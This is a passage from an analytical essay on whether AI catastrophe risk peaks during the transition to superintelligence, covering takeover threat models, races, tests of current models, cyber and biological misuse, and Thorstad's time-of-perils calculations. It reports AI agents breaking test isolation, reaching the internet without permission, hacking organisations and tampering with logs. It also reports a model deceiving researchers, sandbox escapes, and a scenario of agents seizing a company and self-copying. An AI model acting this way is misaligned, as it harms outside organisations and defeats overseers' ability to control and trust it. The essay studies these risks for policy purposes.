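AI could speed up defence as well as attack, so speed alone doesn't favour attackers. Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack in largely digital areas such as cybersecurity, although they note that human organisations could still slow the defenders down. The imbalance is greater in biology. AI could help to design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time. The order of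 discoveries matters too, because models could become good at biology before developers have safeguards against misuse, and even a gap of a few months would be dangerous.

The same physical limits can also slow the threats. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and regulators need to give approval. A weapon that requires a new kind of factory, for example, can't be produced until the factory is built. AI may also surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give societies time to prepare. This cause of risk therefore applies more to threats that spread by themselves than to those that need heavy industry. It would produce a peak only if defences eventually caught up. Otherwise the danger would begin during the transition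 and continue after it.

### No second try

Engineers usually learn from failure, but they may have no chance to learn from the most serious AI failure, a takeover. A system too weak to seize control gains little by trying, so it may behave well whatever its aims are. When developers first build a system strong enough to succeed, they will have observed it and its predecessors only in situations where a takeover was impossible. If its aims are bad, the first clear evidence could be the takeover itself, when it would be too late to correct the mistake.

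Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare the problem to building a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch. Amodei is far less pessimistic, but he thinks hidden flaws are especially likely to emerge when AI systems become more powerful than people, because the range of things they could do, including deceiving people, suddenly widens.

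The argument requires an AI system that is both able and willing to seize control. Amodei accepts that millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to. But he disputes the traditional reason for expecting them to. According to that reasoning, developers train models on a huge variety of tasks, and power helps with nearly all of them, so the models learn to seek power in general and eventually do so at people's expense.

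Amodei objects that people mistake this vague conceptual argument for proof, and that it assumes a model devoted to one narrow goal. Real models absorb many human-like characters from their training text. Developers can also train a model in how to go about a task, so it need not choose its methods solely by whether they achieve the goal.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reply to the objection that arguments about AI risk assume a single narrow goal. Yudkowsky says a superintelligence that wants both paperclips and staples is as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips, because power is useful for either. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection that a model may limit the methods it uses. A model that reliably refuses to deceive people would refuse however many goals it had. Mowshowitz expects such habits to fall away as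 systems become more advanced and act more nearly optimally, but nobody has yet been able to test that prediction on a system far above human level.

Another objection is that some systems might try to seize control, but the first attempt need not succeed. AI abilities are uneven, so a system might try too early and fail. In Chan and colleagues' account of the 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Investigators could study all this afterwards because the agents were not capable enough to stop them.

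If capability grows in small steps, there may be several such failures before a system appears that could win, and developers could learn from each. The faster the loop runs, the fewer of these failures there will be. If progress were ten times faster, a period of near misses that would last eighteen months at today's pace would last less than eight weeks, which is hardly enough time for a company to investigate one incident and change how it trains its models.

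Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that most descriptions of such dangers are vague and lack concrete steps from current systems to catastrophe. Christiano has since offered some, which Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises as a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. In this scenario, a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies take over internet-dependent infrastructure, then overthrow the US government. These are specific steps that a company could monitor or block, though the scenario is not a forecast.

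Chin also distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control. If people hand over decisions gradually, there is no first real test and no single moment when a second try becomes impossible. The risk would then be spread over many years, including years after the transition, and its peak would be lower.

### Rivals who cannot afford to wait

A company that tests for three months gives its rivals three months to catch up. If progress were ten times faster than today, rivals could advance as far in those three months as they now would in two and a half years. Companies would therefore lose the most ground by being cautious at the time when they most needed to be.

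Amodei expects competition to make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risk of AI acting against people's wishes. He also argues that stopping is not an option, in a passage from his essay that Glenn Lockwood quotes in online notes. If one company refused to build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

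Theft could have the same effect as a race even if the leader had no close rival. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's view that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which would take months and possibly as long as a year. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. If a company slowed down during an intelligence explosion because it discovered that its models were dangerous, a thief with the same models or methods could race ahead. Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view about stopping now.

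Some evidence suggests that competition does not always override caution. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from release in April 2026 although it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, an ability with obvious commercial value, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Companies also have a financial reason to be careful, because customers will not pay for an agent that lies to them.

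The companies gave up less by making these decisions than they would during an intelligence explosion. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two further models the week before, so it still had new models to sell (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, November 2026, *AI #195*). The delay was short, and a month's delay did not decide the race at that time.

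Both companies also held back a release to customers, but a company could refuse to sell a model and still let it help build the next one. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems internally first, and that outsiders may not see how. The feedback loop depends on this internal use, and outsiders can learn little about it from the public evidence of restraint.

### A lead that becomes decisive

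Fast growth can turn a small lead into a large one. If one developer is three months ahead of another on the same path, and capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are 41% more capable than the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes them eight times as capable.

Chan and colleagues point out that constitutions, courts, armies and markets limit power only as long as no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. They give examples of how these limits could fail. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive advantage, perhaps in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. Later, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

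This danger would exist, and might be greater, even if AI systems obeyed their owners perfectly. It could also cause a catastrophe before anyone gained a decisive lead, because rivals who feared such a lead might threaten or launch an attack to prevent it. That fear would be strongest during the transition, when the outcome was still undecided.

Diffusion is the main protection against domination by one company. Rivals copy ideas, hire away staff and publish models of their own, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A lag that short offers some protection at today's pace, but it would mean a sixteenfold gap if capability doubled every month. Diffusion would have to speed up along with the research, and a company could slow it down by keeping its best systems for internal use.

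A developer with systems eight times as capable on some index would not necessarily have a matching lead in power, because it would still depend on chips, electricity and a government that can send police to its data centres. The danger is therefore greatest if the developer is a state, or a company working with one, since it would already have these other sources of power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that gains in capability could also favour defenders in some areas, which would make the balance of power more stable.

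### How likely the proponents think it is

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most extreme view, that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. For them, almost all the risk is a step risk that people take by building it. They want to prevent that step altogether because inspectors could do little to make it safer.

Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world and people would be powerless to stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip". A 50% chance spread evenly over three years is about 21% a year, roughly two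 hundred times the steady annual rate that would give Ord's one-in-ten risk from AI over a century.

Patel records him as saying that the risk of takeover in the next twelve months is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. He also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, the two full-speed figures imply that its arrival would lead to a takeover well over 30% of the time. These estimates rest on one well-informed person's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to test them against. They cover only the approach to superintelligence and its first years, so they support a high risk soon but don't show that the risk would fall later.

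Amodei is more hopeful. He calls misalignment a real risk but rejects the argument from first principles that it is inevitable, or even probable. In January 2026, he wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. By June he was more worried about the timing. Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure, and he wrote that biological risks might follow soon and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind".

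Amodei thinks the danger is smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but his position gives more support to special oversight. Rules that make every company careful could remove much of the risk if careful companies can get through the transition safely, but if no amount of care is enough, rules can help only by preventing the transition.

### What tests of current models can show

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. The result suggests that greater capability doesn't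 automatically bring better behaviour. It also shows that tests can catch a bad model and that a company will sometimes act on the findings.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which was released a few months earlier. Developers can evidently reduce a known fault even while making a model more capable.

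The 3.1% figure comes from a weakened sandbox, and the model's rate of breaking out in normal use could be much lower. But even a low rate matters when a company runs many copies. If 20 million AI researchers each broke a rule once in 100,000 working days, they would commit 200 violations a day. Most would be harmless, but the argument about successors requires only one undetected violation that changes how the company trains its next model.

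Even a perfect test score gives limited assurance. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the conditions the model will later operate in. Developers can't safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to seize control of the world, and a simulated opportunity is informative only if the model doesn't detect signs that it is simulated.

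A far stronger system would also have options that Mythos 5.2 lacks, such as deceiving its testers in ways they could not detect, so its failure rate could be higher or lower than 3.1% for reasons that no current test measures. The results are more informative about the start of the transition, when models not much stronger than these would build the first successors. Developers who find a fault at that stage can still keep the model out of their research and retrain it.

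## Dangers from AI that is not yet superintelligent

An AI system could help someone kill a great many people long before it could do most AI research. Critics of the claim that risk peaks during the transition can argue from this that weaker AI may itself cause a catastrophe, in which case oversight that starts with the transition starts too late. They can also make the more modest argument that weaker AI does damage that leaves societies less able to get through the transition. Risk would then still peak during the transition, but much of the work of reducing it would have to happen earlier.

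Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares current models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He thinks later systems may be closer to the material for nuclear weapons, because they could endanger humanity as a whole. If that division is right, the dangers from earlier systems are serious, but humanity can survive them.

### Attacks on computer systems

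Attackers already use AI at most stages of a break-in. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods match those of Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. Detection used to slow attackers down because people had to build new tools, and automation removes much of that delay. In another case, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

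Anthropic sees only what happens on its own platform, and it chose the most notable cases it caught. The cases therefore don't show how common such attacks are, or how far the attackers would have got without AI. In all but one case, the attackers used models weaker than Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest classes. The exception was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Rules that covered only the most powerful systems would have missed nearly all of this activity.

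Attackers can also use a victim's own AI. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that an attacker had used a stolen key to a company's AI account for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The damage could be greater if the AI had more authority. If a bank let an AI agent move money between accounts, thieves who took control of the agent would not need advanced AI of their own, because the agent would already have the access they wanted. This danger grows as companies give AI access to money and internal systems, even if the AI gets no smarter, so there is no particular reason for it to peak during the transition.

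On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and others could find them too. The companies told the US government, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

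Officials were less consistent about how serious the problem was. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

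Both sides can cite this case. AI that is not superintelligent found a flaw in something that almost everyone relies on. But defenders found it first, and a replacement already exists, since the newer "post-quantum" standards rest on different mathematics. Both companies have moved up their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Each organisation carries a state risk until it switches. If the weaknesses affect message encryption as well as digital signatures, switching won't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

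### Agents that exceed their limits

Some of the 2026 break-ins had no human attacker. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

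These incidents show that an agent can do real damage to outsiders without anyone intending it. They are weaker evidence that such damage could be catastrophic before the transition. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would need either access to something very dangerous, such as the controls of a power grid, or the ability to keep going when people try to stop it. Companies could grant that access today. The ability to resist everyone trying to shut it down is much closer to what people fear from the transition, so the escapes may be more relevant to that period than to the one before it.

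### Help with biological weapons

Biology is the field where weaker AI could most plausibly cause a catastrophe by itself, because people can't recall a contagious pathogen the way they can usually patch a computer system and restore its data. The best controlled study is also in biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in mid-2025, they spent four hours a day in a laboratory, working without human guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous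 questions. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI therefore gave no measurable advantage in completing the core tasks, but it seemed to help people get further. The success rate was higher with AI in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without; a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

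Only nine participants completed the core tasks, whereas experts and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to do so. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. It also left out steps a real attacker would need to complete, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It was still far larger than earlier laboratory trials, two of which had eight and ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

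AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. A senior researcher on the laboratory trial recalled in a post for METR (2026) that, by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

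Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The usual explanation for the gap between the computer and the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only through practice. That explanation therefore seems incomplete, and better models might help novices more than it implies. One task began with choosing pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that the manual work was the obstacle. But only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the completion rate to 41%.

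The 41% may overstate everyone else's manual skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, bad advice evidently caused some failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They think a new trial could find a larger effect. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

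A larger effect on novices would increase the danger, but less than proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect. That is still a large increase in risk, because such an outbreak could kill millions.

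Experts may be a greater worry than novices because they already have the skills and laboratories. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before. Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, including work on making viruses more transmissible. In one case, the company banned a service that gave virologists covert access to its models. The operator was back within days and later, when Claude refused questions, sent them to other companies' more permissive models.

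These cases show that one company's safeguards can push a determined user towards a weaker or less guarded model without ending the work. They are not evidence that anyone was preparing an attack. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), says nobody can determine from the cases whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them. Some of the users may have hidden their identities only because Anthropic doesn't serve their countries.

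### How small harms could add up

An existential catastrophe might result from many smaller disruptions rather than a pandemic or other single disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes human extinction or irreversible decline, from accumulative risk, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions. These disruptions interact and weaken institutions until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

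Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made it hard to know what to believe, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust one another or the authorities riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society with working institutions might have restored power and repaired the damage.

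If AI incidents weaken a society, its risk of collapse can rise even if shocks become no larger or more frequent. Suppose a healthy society collapses only under a shock that comes once in 200 years, while a weakened one collapses under a shock that comes once in 20. The yearly risk of collapse then rises from 0.5% to 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why counting only the direct victims of each AI incident could miss most of the harm.

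Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The world recovered from COVID-19, and the same connections that spread the virus also helped spread vaccines. A permanent collapse would need a further cause, such as a war that destroyed the means of rebuilding.

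Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will interact. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and that monitoring could reveal early warning signs. But the paper does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so the argument shows how a catastrophe could happen without showing how likely it is.

The strength of this argument also depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. If the leaders of AI companies are right, the transition could be over before 2040, and institutions could erode for only a few years beforehand. If AGI arrives around 2050, as the median expert expects, they could erode for decades. So people who expect slow progress have more reason to worry about accumulative risk before the transition than those who expect fast progress.

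Even if Kasirzadeh is right about the erosion, most of the risk could still fall in the transition. Suppose that erosion creates a 2% chance of irreversible collapse before the transition and also doubles the risk of the transition from 10% to 20%, because distrustful governments can't agree on rules or respond to warnings. The total risk is then about 21.6%, with about nine tenths of it in the transition. The earlier period would hold more of the risk only if its chance of collapse exceeded about 17%. Yet preventing the erosion would cut the total to 10%, so work before the transition could remove more than half of the risk.

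On these invented figures, the risk is concentrated in the transition, but it would be a mistake to put all the effort there. Kasirzadeh similarly recommends combining central oversight of advanced AI development with a network of bodies that watch for accumulating damage in particular sectors.

### Whether societies can recover and learn

People who think the risk peaks during the transition to superintelligence can accept that weaker AI does serious harm, but reply that societies recover from most of it and learn something each time. A failure during the transition could leave nobody able to try again.

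Much of what happened in 2026 fits this reply. Companies investigated the agents that broke out of their tests, and organisations that use vulnerable cryptography now have a reason to replace it. Early harms can also lead to better rules. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so a law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the evidence was clear enough to support mandatory testing for four specific risks, including biological weapons and loss of control.

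But a warning is useful only if people act on it. After the biology cases came out in September, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that no US government policy required companies to test frontier models for such risks, Gounder reported. Lessons from weak systems may also not apply to stronger ones that are better at hiding what they do.

Societies may also not have time to recover from earlier harms before the transition to superintelligence begins. If a cyberattack or financial collapse does damage that takes ten years to repair, and the transition begins in three years, societies will enter it still damaged. The sooner the transition begins, the less time they will have to recover from harms that they could otherwise have repaired.

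The reply fails most clearly for an engineered pandemic. The first successful attack could kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine, so it should not count as a useful warning. It would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, since the survivors might rebuild. But even without superintelligence, a pathogen that was both extremely lethal and hard to contain, or several released together, could do permanent damage.

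One attack would also not remove the danger of another. The methods would still exist, along with any AI models people had already downloaded, so the danger is a state risk that grows with the number of people able to act on it. If 20 groups a year could attempt such an attack, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, the yearly risk would be about 2%. If cheaper and more widely available tools raised the number of groups to 200, the risk would be about 18%, even if no group became more skilled. A model much weaker than a superintelligence might add many groups to that count if anyone could download it, whereas a superintelligence locked inside one company's data centre would add none.

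## Whether risk falls once superintelligence exists

Temporary oversight is enough only if the danger is also temporary. The estimates from Christiano and others don't show whether it is. People who expect the risk to fall usually rely on the idea of a time of perils, which is older than the current debate about AI.

### From Sagan to Shulman

In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined intelligent life on many planets discovering science and soon gaining the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations limit how they use that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the rest die out. The philosopher Derek Parfit had the related idea that people now live at the hinge of history, an especially influential period. In *The Precipice*, Ord repeats Sagan's view that people have become powerful without becoming equally wise.

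Sagan thought that civilisations would have to settle other planets to survive. The researcher Carl Shulman gives more reasons for optimism, and thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Several of his reasons concern resilience. A rich and technically advanced society could withstand natural disasters. Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases. Countries not involved in a nuclear war could survive the cold that followed, and local factories could rebuild industry from small supply chains. Settlements in space would survive a disaster confined to one planet.

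Shulman's other reasons are about AI, and they matter most here. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources. It could also make agreements last. A treaty between human governments lasts only if every later government keeps it, but Shulman imagines AI police systems enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The world would keep changing until it reached a stable condition. That condition wouldn't necessarily be good, since a permanent dictatorship would also be stable.

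### What a lower risk later would be worth

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses a simple model by Ord to work out how much depends on the later risk.

The model assumes that each century people survive is worth v, that each century carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe, and that nothing after a catastrophe has any value. People survive i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

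v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four times as much as one century, and at 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. Their chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If they survive, they get this century's value, v, plus the value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, which is f × v.

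Cutting the risk r by a tenth is worth 0.1v, whatever the size of r. When r is 20%, the cut raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v. When r is 1%, the cut raises the chance by only 0.1 points, but survival is worth 100v. In this model, pessimism about the risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it, because people who escape one very dangerous century soon face another. People often assume that it does, as Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) notes.

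Thorstad tries several changes to the model. At a risk of 20% per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. Even a 10% cut in every century's risk would be worth only about 0.56v in the original model. Only adding a time of perils, in which risk starts high and then drops, makes a large difference.

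Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the first two centuries and q in every century after that. People then have a 64% chance of surviving both dangerous centuries. Those two centuries add 1.44v to the value of the future, and later centuries add 64% of v(1 − q)/q. The table compares several values of q. The third column is for a perfect regime that removes all the risk from the first two centuries and then lapses.

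| Later risk per century (q) | Value of the future | Value with a perfect two-century regime | Gain from cutting this century's risk by 10% | Chance of surviving the ten centuries after the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,401v | 10,001v | 160v | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 641v | 1,001v | 16v | 99% |
| 1% | 65v | 101v | 1.6v | 90% |
| 20% | 4v | 6v | 0.1v | 11% |

The perfect regime adds 360v if the later risk is 0.1% a century, but only 2v if the risk stays at 20%. At 20%, the regime secures little beyond the two centuries it covers, because humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving the thousand years after it ends. Temporary oversight is therefore sufficient only if the later risk is very low, and a government that expected the risk to stay high would have to keep its oversight in place or replace it.

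### How long and how low

The dangerous period also has to be short. If the risk afterwards falls to 0.1% a century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16v if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should spend heavily on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die whatever happens and might do better to enjoy the time left. Thorstad finds it hard to see how reducing existential risk could have astronomical value if the dangerous period lasts close to fifty centuries, or if the later risk is close to 1% a century.

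A transition that lasts years or decades easily meets the condition on length. The condition that later risk be low is harder to meet, and how low the risk must be depends on what one wants to show. Thorstad is testing the view that reducing existential risk matters vastly more than other good causes, and that view requires a future that is likely to be extremely long. A forum post titled *Summary* gives a calculation from another of Thorstad's papers, in which humanity needs a risk of roughly one in a million per century to have even a tiny chance of lasting a billion years.

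The case for special oversight requires a much smaller fall in risk than astronomical value does. Over the two dangerous centuries and the thousand years after them, if the later risk is 1% a century, the dangerous period accounts for 36 of the 42 percentage points of total risk, or about 85%. If the later risk stays at 20% a century, it accounts for 36 of 93, or 39%. So a later risk of 1%, though too high for astronomical value, still leaves most of the risk over those 1,200 years in the dangerous period.

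Over an unlimited future, any constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe, however small it is. In this example, 36% of outcomes end in catastrophe during the perils and the other 64% do so later, whether the later rate is 1% or one in a million. Most of all future risk therefore lies in the transition only if the rate keeps falling quickly towards zero, which Shulman's permanent treaties might achieve. A government is more likely to plan for decades or centuries, and over those periods it makes little practical difference whether a very small rate is constant or falling.

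### Why Thorstad doubts that risk will fall

Pessimists think existential risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning could predict that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain how people will learn to manage those technologies. *High risk, low reward* considers three such explanations.

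One reason risk might fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that civilisation will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad replies that Ord doesn't explain why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk so much. He tests the idea using unity. Several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people. If one of them came to act for all of humanity, it would represent at most twenty times as many people as before, so Thorstad reckons that reducing existential risk would become at most twenty times as important to it. That is a large increase, but he thinks pessimists need one many times larger.

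Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic explanation in 2020. In his model, consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. The risk is proportional to C^ε ÷ H^β, where C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they shift resources to safety. Risk first rises and then falls towards zero, as some economists think pollution does when countries grow rich.

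Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments that risk will fall, but raises several objections. The dangers that worry pessimists, such as misaligned AI and engineered pandemics, come from new technology and not mainly from consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it. The proof also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, but a country that pays for global safety gets only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the spending to others. This last objection seems particularly serious for AI, where competition already discourages caution.

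The remaining explanation is space settlement. Ord puts the total risk over the next century at one in six and natural risk at only one in ten thousand, so protection from asteroids and volcanoes hardly changes the total. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. People in distant star systems might have years of warning, but no one could settle there for many millennia.

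The objections show that these arguments are weak, but they don't show that the risk will stay high. Thorstad seems to have become less confident on this point. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) called the idea of a time of perils "probably false", but the later version calls it "not well supported".

### The argument that Thorstad left out

Both versions of the paper deal with AI in a footnote. They note there that AI might end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity that could manage existential risks, but that the issues are too difficult to cover in one paper. Critics complained that most people believe in a time of perils mainly because of AI, so the paper had argued against the weaker reasons and ignored the strongest.

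Thorstad replied that the omission was deliberate. If the other arguments fail, more depends on the argument from AI, so it becomes more important to get that argument right. Thorstad also pointed out that AI is only part of the danger. Ord puts the risk from other human-made threats at 8.6% over the century, nearly as high as the risk from misaligned AI. Suppose people build a perfectly safe superintelligence that does nothing about other threats. If those threats carried a risk of 8.6% in every later century, the future in the two-century example would be worth only about 8v. For the risk to fall far enough, AI would have to actively suppress the other dangers, as Shulman expects it to.

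Shulman's other objection concerns uncertainty. Suppose there is an even chance that the later risk will be 0.1% a century or 20%. The correct method is to average the values of the two futures, 641v and 4v, which gives 322v. Averaging the two rates instead gives a risk of about 10% and a future worth only 7v. The safer possibility supplies nearly all the value, so Thorstad's conclusion would require near certainty that people will never reach a safe and stable condition. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a similar point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

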